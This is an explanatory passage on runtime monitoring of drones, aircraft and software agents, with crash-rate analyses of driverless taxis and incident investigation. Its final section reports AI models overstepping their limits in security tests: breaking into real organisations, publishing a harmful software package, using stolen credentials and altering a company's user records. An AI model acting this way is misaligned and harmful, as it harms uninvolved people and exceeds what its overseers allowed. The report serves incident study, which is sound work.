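Tests before release can't reveal a fault that begins later or exists only in the version customers use. Operators can look for such faults with a runtime monitor, software that compares a system's behaviour with its specification while the system operates. A monitor observes the system's actions and, unlike a filter, doesn't have to approve each one. If it detects a violation, it raises an alarm, which may go to a person or switch control to a fallback controller.

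*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), places monitoring between testing and proof. A monitor checks only the current run, but it does so on the real machine in the actual weather.

### Turning a rule into a monitor

Engineers often write the rule in temporal logic, as they do for shields, and a program translates it into the monitor's code. The two main operators are "always" and "eventually", and either can have a time limit. Two rules for the delivery drone might be:

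- Always stay above 10 metres (between take-off and landing).
- If the battery falls below 20%, land within 60 seconds.

For the height rule, the monitor subtracts 10 from each altitude reading and keeps the smallest result so far:

signed distance = minimum over time of (altitude − 10)

| Reading | Altitude (m) | Altitude − 10 | Signed distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
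| 2 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 9.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A negative value means that the drone has broken the rule, and no later reading can change that. A positive value shows how close the drone came to breaking it. If the lowest value across a fleet falls from 3 metres one week to half a metre the next, the operator has a warning before any violation. Like the safety filter, though, the monitor depends on the reported altitude, so an altimeter error makes both unreliable.

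When two rules must both hold, the monitor takes the smaller of their signed distances. If the distances are in different units, such as 0.4 metres and 3 seconds, engineers must first decide how many seconds are as serious as a metre.

Monitors are shorter when written in a specialised language. Schirmer gives the example of a rule that the altitude must rise over three readings in a row within a second of any command to climb. The rule takes three lines in RTLola, a language for monitors, and about 40 in handwritten pseudocode with a separate timer. Short rules can still be wrong, and Schirmer's verification tool found serious errors in monitor specifications that came from interviews with aviation experts. In one, a monitor gave a laser sensor and an optical sensor trust scores that added up to 1 and selected any sensor that scored at least 0.5, so it selected both when each scored exactly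 0.5.

### Verdicts that have to wait

A monitor can't tell whether the drone has complied with the battery rule as soon as the rule applies. Suppose the charge falls below 20% at 14:00:00 and the monitor starts a 60-second timer. At 14:00:30 the drone is still in the air and has neither obeyed the rule nor broken it. It would comply by landing at 14:00:48, for example. If it is still flying at 14:01:00, it has broken the rule, and an alarm then comes too late to prevent the violation.

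Engineers can add an earlier warning. A drone at 60 metres that descends at 2 metres per second needs 30 seconds to land, so the monitor can raise an alarm if the descent hasn't begun by 14:00:30.

For some rules, waiting doesn't help. While a system is still operating, a finite record can settle some questions and leave others open:

| Rule | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
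|---|---|---|
| Always stay above 10 metres | No | Yes, with one low reading |
| Reach the depot at some point | Yes, on arrival | No |
| Land within 60 seconds of this battery warning | Yes | Yes |
| Answer every complaint within 14 days | No | Yes |
| Answer every complaint eventually | No | No |

Researchers call a rule monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some further events would settle whether the system keeps or breaks it. "Answer every complaint eventually" is not monitorable, because another complaint can always arrive and a late answer can always follow. A monitor can give only a provisional verdict on this rule, such as "presumably false" while a complaint is waiting and "presumably true" when none is.

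The log of a completed flight shows conclusively whether the drone obeyed the height rule on that flight, but not whether it will obey the rule on the next one.

Memory is another limit. A monitor can update the average of the last second's readings from a few running totals, but it has to keep every reading to find the median. Schirmer therefore recommends that monitors use only statistics like the average in flight, and leaves the others for log analysis.

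### Flight tests of constraint monitors

A monitor can check whether the system is keeping to its constraint, whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold, or how familiar the system's input is. Checking the constraint itself gives the clearest result.

In a DLR flight test that Schirmer describes, a drone had to visit ten waypoints in order. One rule required it to stay within 10 metres of the planned path, and another gave it 30 seconds to come within 5 metres of the next waypoint. Once the drone had joined the path, it stayed within the 10-metre limit until the mission ended. But it reached waypoint 4 late and never came within 5 metres of waypoint 9, and a monitor with only the path rule would have missed both failures.

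NASA tested a larger set of monitors on an eight-rotor drone, as Ancel, Moore and colleagues report in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. In 61 flights, the system only logged the responses it would have chosen, and engineers checked them afterwards. In 54 later flights, it sent its commands to the autopilot.

| Hazard | Response |
|---|---|
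| Less than 50 feet (15 metres) to an obstacle | Hover |
| Lost radio link with the pilot | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Less than 200 seconds of flying time left | Land at once |
| Satellite navigation below its failure level | Land at once |

When several hazards occurred together, the system chose the most urgent response. On one flight, the drone was between two buildings and above a dense crowd, and the system ordered it to land instead of hovering. The buildings and crowds existed only in software, so the tests endangered nobody. For the same reason, the team considers the results good verification but not full validation. The paper describes two flights in detail but gives no rates of missed hazards or false alarms.

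Logging a monitor's responses before enabling them is sensible, because engineers can find false alarms before one forces a landing. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), a case study with the aircraft maker Volocopter, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station during a test flight, and the researchers regard automatic responses as a later step.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

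By the time a monitor reports that the drone is below 10 metres, the violation has already happened. A monitor of the proof's assumptions can often warn earlier. For the drone, it could check three of them:

- *Model error:* does the measured height match the predicted one to within the margin?
- *Sensor freshness:* is the latest height reading less than 0.1 seconds old?
- *Operational design domain:* is the wind below 10 metres per second, with no ice?

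A monitor can miss a fault if it compares predicted and actual heights over too short a period. The drone's cold battery reduces its braking from 3 to 2 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second of braking, the drone is only half a centimetre lower than the model predicts, which no monitor would detect. After a second, it is half a metre lower. A monitor that compares heights over a second could therefore detect the weak battery the first time the drone brakes, perhaps at a height of 60 metres, where the error does no harm.

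A false assumption doesn't necessarily lead to a violation. Schirmer gives the example of a monitor that assumes a sensor's reading changes at every step. If that assumption is true, the monitor is guaranteed never to receive six identical readings in a row. The readings 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 contradict the assumption, but the guarantee still holds.

To save computation, Schirmer's monitor checks the simple assumption continuously and the more complicated guarantee only after the assumption fails. On logs of 10 million events, this reduced processing time by 8 to 64% when the assumption always held. When every event contradicted the assumption, processing took 19 to 34% longer. The method suits assumptions that rarely fail, but engineers still have to provide enough computing power for when they do.

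He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, developed a NASA monitor for an aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera. The monitor's rules cover several parts of the system:

| What the monitor checks | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| The constraint | Near the right edge, don't keep heading right for more than 10 seconds |
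| The network's output | The estimates must not freeze or jump about |
| The operational design domain | Operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm |
| The camera | Dirt must not block important parts of the image for long |

The time limits come from simulated runs at different hours. The designers had trained the network only on images from 9 am. It worked well around midday, but after 2 pm the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and performance dropped. The rule nevertheless allows operation until 2:30 pm. A clock is also an imperfect substitute for detecting shadows, because their position depends on the season and the runway's direction.

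Besides stopping the aircraft, the monitor can switch between two networks. One performed better overall but was more sensitive to dirt in certain parts of the image, so the monitor switches to the other when it detects dirt there. The study by He and Schumann was done entirely in a flight simulator and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. DLR's 2025 article *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* offers stronger evidence that such monitoring is practical, reporting flight tests in which the monitoring supported performance as well as safety.

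DLR also used a second sensor to check a network's output in flight. The network searched images from a drone's camera for people near a landing site, with mannequins used in place of people. For each person the network reported, the monitor checked whether a laser scanner had detected an object in the same part of the scene within the last 200 milliseconds. Pictures in Schirmer's thesis show the monitor confirming two correct detections and rejecting a false one.

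This can prevent needless aborted landings, but it can't find a person whom the camera network missed, and it would reject a correct detection if the scanner missed the person. If the drone must above all avoid landing on people, treating a detection by either sensor as a possible person would be safer.

### Unfamiliar input

Rules cover only the situations that someone thought of. To detect others, a monitor can measure how much the current input differs from past input. For a camera, this usually works as follows:

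1. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes.
2. The monitor stores the embeddings from successful runs.
3. During operation, it measures how far each new embedding is from the stored ones.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two detectors of this general type with the paper's own method. The first detector groups the stored embeddings into clusters and measures the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster's centre. The second estimates how probable the new embedding is. The paper's own method measures the distance to chosen reference images, so engineers can use that distance in temporal-logic rules.

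For example, a rule might forbid a robot's gripper from picking up an object, and the reference images might show the object lying free. In one run, the distances from four images to the nearest reference image were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold was 0.409. Subtracting each distance from the threshold and taking the minimum gives about −0.02. The value became negative at the last image, in which the gripper had picked up the object.

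The team tested the three methods on simulated robot-arm tasks and compared the methods' reports with the simulator's record. They rated each method by its F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of events that a monitor detects with the share of its reports that are correct.

| Method | Average F1 | Sorting blocks | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference images | 0.817 | 0.593 | 0.961 |
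| Probability estimate | 0.790 | below 0.593 | 0.992 |
| Nearest cluster | 0.751 | 0.585 | 0.815 |

No method was best on every task, and all three did poorly at sorting. The scores measure how well each method judged the robot's task, which only indirectly tests whether the method can recognise unfamiliar scenes.

A monitor's threshold also affects how many events it misses and how many of its reports are wrong. In a simulated navigation task, the monitor with the best F1 threshold detected 83% of the moments when the robot was at its goal, and 87% of its reports were correct. With a more cautious threshold, it detected 93%, but only 79% of its reports were correct. Kapoor and colleagues set the cautious threshold by conformal prediction, whose guarantee is likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

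How unfamiliar an input is doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. A newly painted van may be harmless even though it looks unlike anything in a drone's records, while a familiar street may have an invisible downdraught. An alarm about unfamiliar input is therefore a reason to slow down or ask a person, but it is only weak evidence that the system is about to break a rule.

### Why most alarms can be false

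Suppose the drone violates a constraint on 1 step in 10,000. Its monitor detects 99% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal steps. In a million steps, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal step | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. At ten steps per second, the operator would receive a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

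Perfect detection would hardly help, since it would add just one real alarm. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

A common remedy is to ignore brief alarms. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce their rate to about one in a million steps, and the monitor would still catch 97% of violations that lasted three steps. But false alarms tend to come in runs, for instance when low sun dazzles a camera for a minute. The rule also delays every real alarm by two steps, in which time a drone sinking at 5 metres per second drops a metre.

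Both aviation projects allow some delay. NASA's runway monitor tolerates short, infrequent breaches of its rules, and one of Schirmer's monitors raises an alarm only if the number of visible satellites, averaged over a second, falls below seven.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the operating conditions. If violations become 100 times more common in a storm, occurring on 1 step in 100, half of the same monitor's alarms will be real. But an operator who has learned in calm weather that most alarms are false may ignore them in the storm. This habit, called alarm fatigue, can make an accurate monitor useless.

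### Time to intervene

An alarm helps only if enough time remains to act on it. The monitor has to detect the problem, someone or something has to choose a response, and the machine has to carry it out.

NASA's drone checked its distance to obstacles twice a second, and its onboard software produced outputs at least once a second. A delivery drone with the same settings, flying straight towards a wall at 10 metres per second, could travel 5 metres before the next check and another 10 before the command to brake. That would use up almost all of the 15.24-metre warning distance. The settings may be adequate for slower flight, but engineers need to calculate the warning distance from the drone's speed and braking power.

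The response to a monitor's alarm can also take too long. In DLR simulations, a monitor ended a flight when an aircraft crossed a virtual fence, and the aircraft then had to reach the ground within a buffer zone. Winged aircraft with parachutes always landed within their 400-metre buffer. A gyrocopter, which descends slowly on a freely turning rotor, sometimes drifted beyond its 1,200-metre buffer in a strong tailwind, even though the monitor worked correctly each time. Schirmer suggests enlarging the buffer or prohibiting flights in such wind.

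People usually need more time than software to respond to a warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, warns that monitoring gives little protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. On one NASA flight, the battery monitor signalled that the drone should land immediately, but the pilot overrode it and made the drone hover. A ground operator confirmed that the battery was low, and the pilot then flew back towards the launch point and landed. The 200-second threshold left time for this check, whereas with only 20 seconds left the pilot would have had to trust the alarm.

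Stopping isn't always safe. According to the survey, a robot can cause harm if it stops while balancing or carrying a load. For each alarm, engineers therefore need to choose a response that suits what the machine is doing.

### Agents that work for hours

A software agent may take hundreds of actions in one session. If a monitor judges each action separately and has a 1% false-alarm rate, a session of 500 normal actions will produce about five false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, over 99% of such sessions will have at least one. The monitor can also miss harm that no single action reveals.

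*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 bank transfer. One such transfer is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest fraud. The refund agent could similarly pay €195 to the same bank account 40 times in an afternoon, each time for a different order. Every payment is below the €200 limit and no order is refunded too much, but the account receives €7,800 in total.

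To detect a series of related payments, a monitor needs a running total for each account. RTLola can start a separate counter whenever a new account appears and close it after a set period. Closing counters keeps the monitor's memory from growing without limit, but if they close after a day, the monitor will not connect payments spread over a month.

The order of actions may matter as much as their total. Schirmer describes a language for writing rules about order and applies it to a drone that lands on a ship. The drone has to take up a position near the ship, hold it, move above the landing point, and descend. After the flight, software divides the log into these stages and identifies those in which the drone broke a rule. It can also calculate the smallest change to the flight that would have satisfied every rule. This took about six minutes for a log of 25,348 entries, which is fast enough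 for studying a failed landing but far too slow to use during flight.

An agent's behaviour can also change gradually without breaking any rule. Marín and Chaudhary propose comparing its recent actions with an earlier reference period. Suppose the refund agent used to pay 60% of requests, refuse 30% and forward 10% to a manager. Last week the figures were 80%, 15% and 5%. One measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each new share by the logarithm of its ratio to the old share and adds up the results:

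0.80 × ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.09

The value would be zero if nothing had changed. The monitor raises an alarm when the value exceeds a threshold, but it can't determine the cause. A new language model might be too generous, or a faulty batch of shoes might have led to more valid complaints. Someone has to read a sample of the conversations to find out.

There is much less evidence for these methods than for monitors on drones. According to Marín and Chaudhary, the agent platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control permissions, restrict tools and keep logs. Amazon's policy checks evaluate each action without memory of earlier ones. Marín and Chaudhary's system adds that memory. They have written the software and worked through two attack scenarios by hand, but they leave measuring its performance to later work.

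Kang and colleagues' telephone-support experiment is still the most relevant test. In it, following the whole conversation worked much better than checking only proposed changes. But their guard advised the agent about its next step, and the customers were simulated, so the result doesn't show how many alarms a sequence monitor would raise in a real shop. The shop could find out as NASA did, by logging the alarms for a month before letting the monitor stop any payments.

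## Safety records of deployed systems

A fleet in service meets weather, traffic and customers that its testers may not have thought of. If the operator records both accidents and how much the fleet was used, dividing the first by the second gives an accident rate for real operation. For cars, use, or exposure, is usually measured as distance driven. Driverless taxis have an unusually large public record of this kind, mainly because one company, Waymo, publishes its mileage. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), other operators don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

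### Waymo's crash rates

On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
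|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the percentage reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. These percentages therefore depend heavily on how the benchmark is built.

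The reductions also differ by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, while Waymo had 88, almost half of its injury crashes.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark for injury crashes roughly like this:

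1. Take police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. Count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Comparing a fleet with the first figure would make it look twice as dangerous as it is.
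3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.
4. Correct for unreported crashes. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human figure accordingly.

The last step, dividing by 0.68, raises a rate by almost half. Without it, the overall benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction about 74%. The 32% is also a national estimate that may not fit each city. Crashes in which an airbag inflates provide a check, because Waymo does not apply this correction to them, and the reduction is again 82%.

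People crash more often late at night, but the method can't adjust for time of day because human mileage is available only as a yearly average. Waymo's cities also have hardly any snow, so the comparison provides no evidence about driving in snow.

Changes in the reporting rules can distort a record too. NHTSA once required operators to report very minor contacts, so the data include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. In June 2025 the agency introduced a minimum level of damage for some reports. A fall in total reports after that date may therefore result from the rule change rather than from safer driving. Waymo largely avoids this problem by comparing injuries and airbag deployments, which operators still have to report.

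The latest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The data page uses the same methods, so reviewers have examined the methods but not the results for the other 215 million miles.

### Independent counts

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, addressed the reporting problem by removing minor crashes from the operators' reports, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes from all operators between 2021 and 2024, 159 met this standard or might have, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars.

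The Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 75%. The team's judgement of which crashes were reportable is subjective, but it agrees fairly well with other information in the reports, which mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the team considered reportable and 16% of those it did not.

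The average combines cities with very different results. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

For San Francisco, Waymo's study uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives extra weight to the neighbourhoods its cars use and IIHS took the whole urban area. If central streets really are that much more dangerous, IIHS understates Waymo's advantage there. Both studies still find a large reduction in injury crashes, 90% in Waymo's and 76% in IIHS's, although the IIHS figure comes from only about five Waymo crashes.

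Comparing crash types doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every operator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort operators' reports into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. These results are consistent with Waymo's figures, but they can't show whether the other operators' vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

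Jang's study also contains a false finding. When it counted a crash as serious if any vehicle was towed, reversing crashes looked 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. But operators tow a driverless car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When the study counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no reversing crashes remained.

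### Empty cars, slow streets and deaths

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from independent researchers. One is that a driverless taxi often has nobody in it to be hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Empty cars therefore bias injury counts as a measure of how well the software drives. They can't explain the whole reduction, because the injury count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and airbag deployments in any vehicle fell just as much.

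Another objection is that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, as Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, points out. Excluding freeways from the benchmark only partly addresses this, since human drivers also use other fast roads.

Waymo also combines the miles driven by all its software versions, whereas Koopman would "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo correctly replies that smaller portions of the record would have less statistical power, but combining versions means that the 82% describes all of them together rather than the one on the road today.

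The evidence is weakest on deaths. When Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, neither of which they directly caused. A researcher quoted by Zipper notes that this is a higher rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. But a fleet with an average death rate would have two or more deaths in that distance about 47% of the time, so the figure is hardly evidence either way. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that around 2 billion miles are needed.

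Teoh and colleagues stress that even a fleet that crashes less often than human drivers is not necessarily "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### Why few crashes can hide many violations

Most traffic violations injure nobody. Passing a school bus while children are getting off is a serious violation, but it appears in crash data only if the car hits something. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were doing this. At the time, its published injury rates were far below those of human drivers.

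A fleet can break a safety rule many times without an injury appearing in its crash record. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fleet drives 250 million miles and meets a stopped school bus every 5,000 miles, or 50,000 times in total. If the cars wrongly pass the bus in 2% of these encounters, they break the rule 1,000 times. If one such violation in 5,000 injures someone, the expected number of injuries is 0.2, and the crash record will most likely contain none.

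To find out whether the fleet keeps this rule, the operator has to divide the number of violations by the number of encounters with buses. The 2% violation rate would then be obvious after a few hundred encounters. The same applies to a drone that sometimes flies below 10 metres over empty fields, or a refund agent whose improper payments nobody complains about.

### New conditions inside an average

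An average can also hide a condition in which the fleet does worse than people. In this invented example, a fleet has just begun to drive through road works at night:

| | Miles (millions) | Fleet's injury crashes | Fleet's rate per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 98 | 49 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Night road works | 2 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 0.73 | 4 |

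The fleet's overall crash rate is 82% below the human rate, but in road works the fleet crashes three times as often as human drivers do. Driving more miles in familiar conditions would lower the overall rate further, even if the fleet became no safer in road works.

Separating the conditions helps only once there is enough data. In its first 100,000 miles in the road works, this fleet would have 1.2 crashes on average and a 30% chance of having none. An operator can't rely on crash rates to discover such a problem early, and also needs to look at near misses and broken rules.

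The crash comparison also leaves out some operating conditions. NHTSA (2026) has published Waymo's account of seven cars that entered freeway lanes closed for construction on one day in May 2026. The comparison covers only surface streets, so freeway events like these cannot affect its result, however many occur.

### Disengagements and interventions

Developers who test driverless cars with a person on board count disengagements, the moments when that person takes over or the software hands back control. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so the numbers build up quickly. California collects them from companies that test there.

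The number of disengagements depends on the driver as well as the car. Over the same 100,000 miles with the same software, a nervous driver might take control 50 times and a relaxed one 5 times. A company can also lower its count by testing on easier roads. The total doesn't include what went wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, classify disengagements as data about the whole system, which can't on their own be used to trace how an error spread from, say, the camera to the program that locates other cars.

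Disengagements are more informative if engineers work out what the car would have done without each takeover. If 3 of a nervous driver's 50 takeovers prevented a collision or a broken rule, engineers can learn much more about the car from those 3 than from the total of 50. When a person takes over just before an impact, a developer could blame the crash on that person. NHTSA's rules therefore cover crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and IIHS counted last-moment takeovers as automated driving.

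This measure is no longer available once the driver leaves the car. Waymo's cars can still ask remote staff for help in unusual situations, but according to Zipper, the full extent of such help across the industry isn't known. The published crash rates therefore describe the cars and their remote helpers together. They are a fair measure of the service as it has run so far, but they may not hold if the fleet grows faster than the remote staff or if many cars need help at once.

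The number of times a filter intervenes is just as ambiguous, as in the earlier example of a refund check that refused nothing for a month. Blocked payments may also fall only because customers made fewer doubtful requests. To interpret a fall, the shop has to know how many payments the agent proposed and how many of them reached the check.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has one of the best-known records of a filtering layer in service. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot described earlier, prevents pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

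Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots, perhaps because it is more recent. A save is much stronger evidence that the system works than an uneventful flight, because an aircraft in a dive with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without it.

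Neither total is reported with the hours flown or the number of dives in which the system failed to act or acted too late. Even if the system had never failed, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would show with 95% confidence only that it fails in at most about 22% of such emergencies. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths, but 12 saves are too few to establish that figure, so it has to rest on other evidence.

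The two totals also leave out unwanted activations, which are the other half of the safety record. These mattered greatly to the designers. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Pilots who can't trust a system may switch it off and lose its protection.

A related system for light aircraft shows how hard it is to prevent collisions without taking control unnecessarily. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a version of NASA's design in more than 60,000 simulated situations, and it prevented a collision in 98.5% of them. They then ran it on position data from more than 8,000 real flights. In over 30% of the flights it would have taken control unnecessarily, especially near airports, a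 problem that a test of collision prevention alone would have missed. Some of these activations came from ordinary manoeuvres such as practice landings, and at least one came from a wrong altitude in the recorded data.

The fighter system also has limits that more saves would not remove. It relies on satellite positioning and a stored terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, so it is vulnerable to errors in either. It also enforces only one constraint. A separate system, which Air Combat Command describes as a later addition, prevents collisions between aircraft.

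### Software agents in ordinary use

For software agents, the equivalent of a crash rate would be the number of rule violations per thousand customer requests or per thousand actions. The violation rates described earlier for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do not measure this, because they were calculated per test conversation. Anthropic's report on its serving faults used real traffic, but it counted misrouted requests, not violations.

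Public collections of AI incidents don't record how much the systems were used, so they can't provide a failure rate on their own. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens (2026)* estimates a rate for autonomous vehicles by dividing incidents by 23.4 million miles driven in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The paper advises caution because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles from only one. The incidents also include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police. For agents, the number of requests or actions is usually recorded only in the operator's logs, so an outsider who counts incidents can't tell whether agents are failing more often or being used more.

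An operator that publishes a violation rate needs to state which requests it sampled, how it looked for violations, and how many requests people reviewed. Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 50,000 requests in a month and a model judge flags 400 of them. Staff review 100 of the flagged requests and confirm 30 violations, which suggests about 120 among all 400. They also review 500 of the other 49,600 requests, chosen at random, and find one violation, which suggests about 99 more among the unflagged requests.

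The estimated total is 219 violations, or 0.44% of requests. If the shop published only the 30 confirmed cases, the rate would appear to be 0.06%, about seven times lower. The estimate is very uncertain, because one violation in 500 cases is compatible with about 3 to 550 violations among the unflagged requests. Reviewing more of the flagged cases would barely narrow that range. To narrow it, the shop would have to read more of the conversations that its judge rated harmless, which is worth doing given how lenient the judge was in Im's experiment.

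## Investigations of incidents

The shop in the last example could estimate how many violations it had without learning what caused any of them. An investigation starts from one violation and looks for its causes. Investigators can often restart an autonomous system from just before the failure and see what it does, which is rarely possible after an accident caused by a person.

### Reconstructing and replaying a failure

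Take the earlier case in which an order total arrived in cents and the refund agent paid €150 on a €100 order. An investigation could go like this:

1. *Reconstruct the events.* The logs show that the customer asked for €150, the agent proposed it, and the check approved it.
2. *Replay them.* Engineers restore the conversation and the database to their state just before the proposal, then let the agent continue 100 times without making real payments. It proposes the €150 refund in 30 of the runs.
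3. *Change one factor.* They correct the total to €100 and replay again. If the agent now proposes the refund in only 2 runs, the wrong total misled the agent as well as the check. If it still does so in about 30, the customer's message probably persuaded it.
4. *Test the safeguards.* They send the recorded proposal to every check the shop owns, including any that were off that day.

Engineers also have to replay a repaired system many times. If the old agent makes the mistake in 30% of replays, one clean replay after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the old agent would also have a clean replay 70% of the time. It would have nine in a row only 4% of the time.

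Most failures have several necessary causes. This payment would not have happened if the units had been correct, or if the agent had refused the request. When a company calls one of these "the cause", it is partly deciding what to fix.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by one outside partner. In these security tests, a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called the flag.

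According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't list the systems in scope. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards it ships with its public models, which is standard in such tests because the aim is to measure what a model can do. The models still had their safety training, so the shaping layer was in place, but most of the filtering layer was missing.

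| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, then used credentials from one of the 15 outside computers that installed it to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the test shut the machine down, searched for it on the internet, and broke into an unrelated system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
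| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target with almost the same name, and downloaded and altered its users' records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, tried to give up, and entered an outside system after the command for giving up failed | The model used up its budget of text |

The incidents comprised seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

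Anthropic found these incidents by searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the search began after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its models. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had noticed anything, so waiting for complaints might have turned up no incidents.

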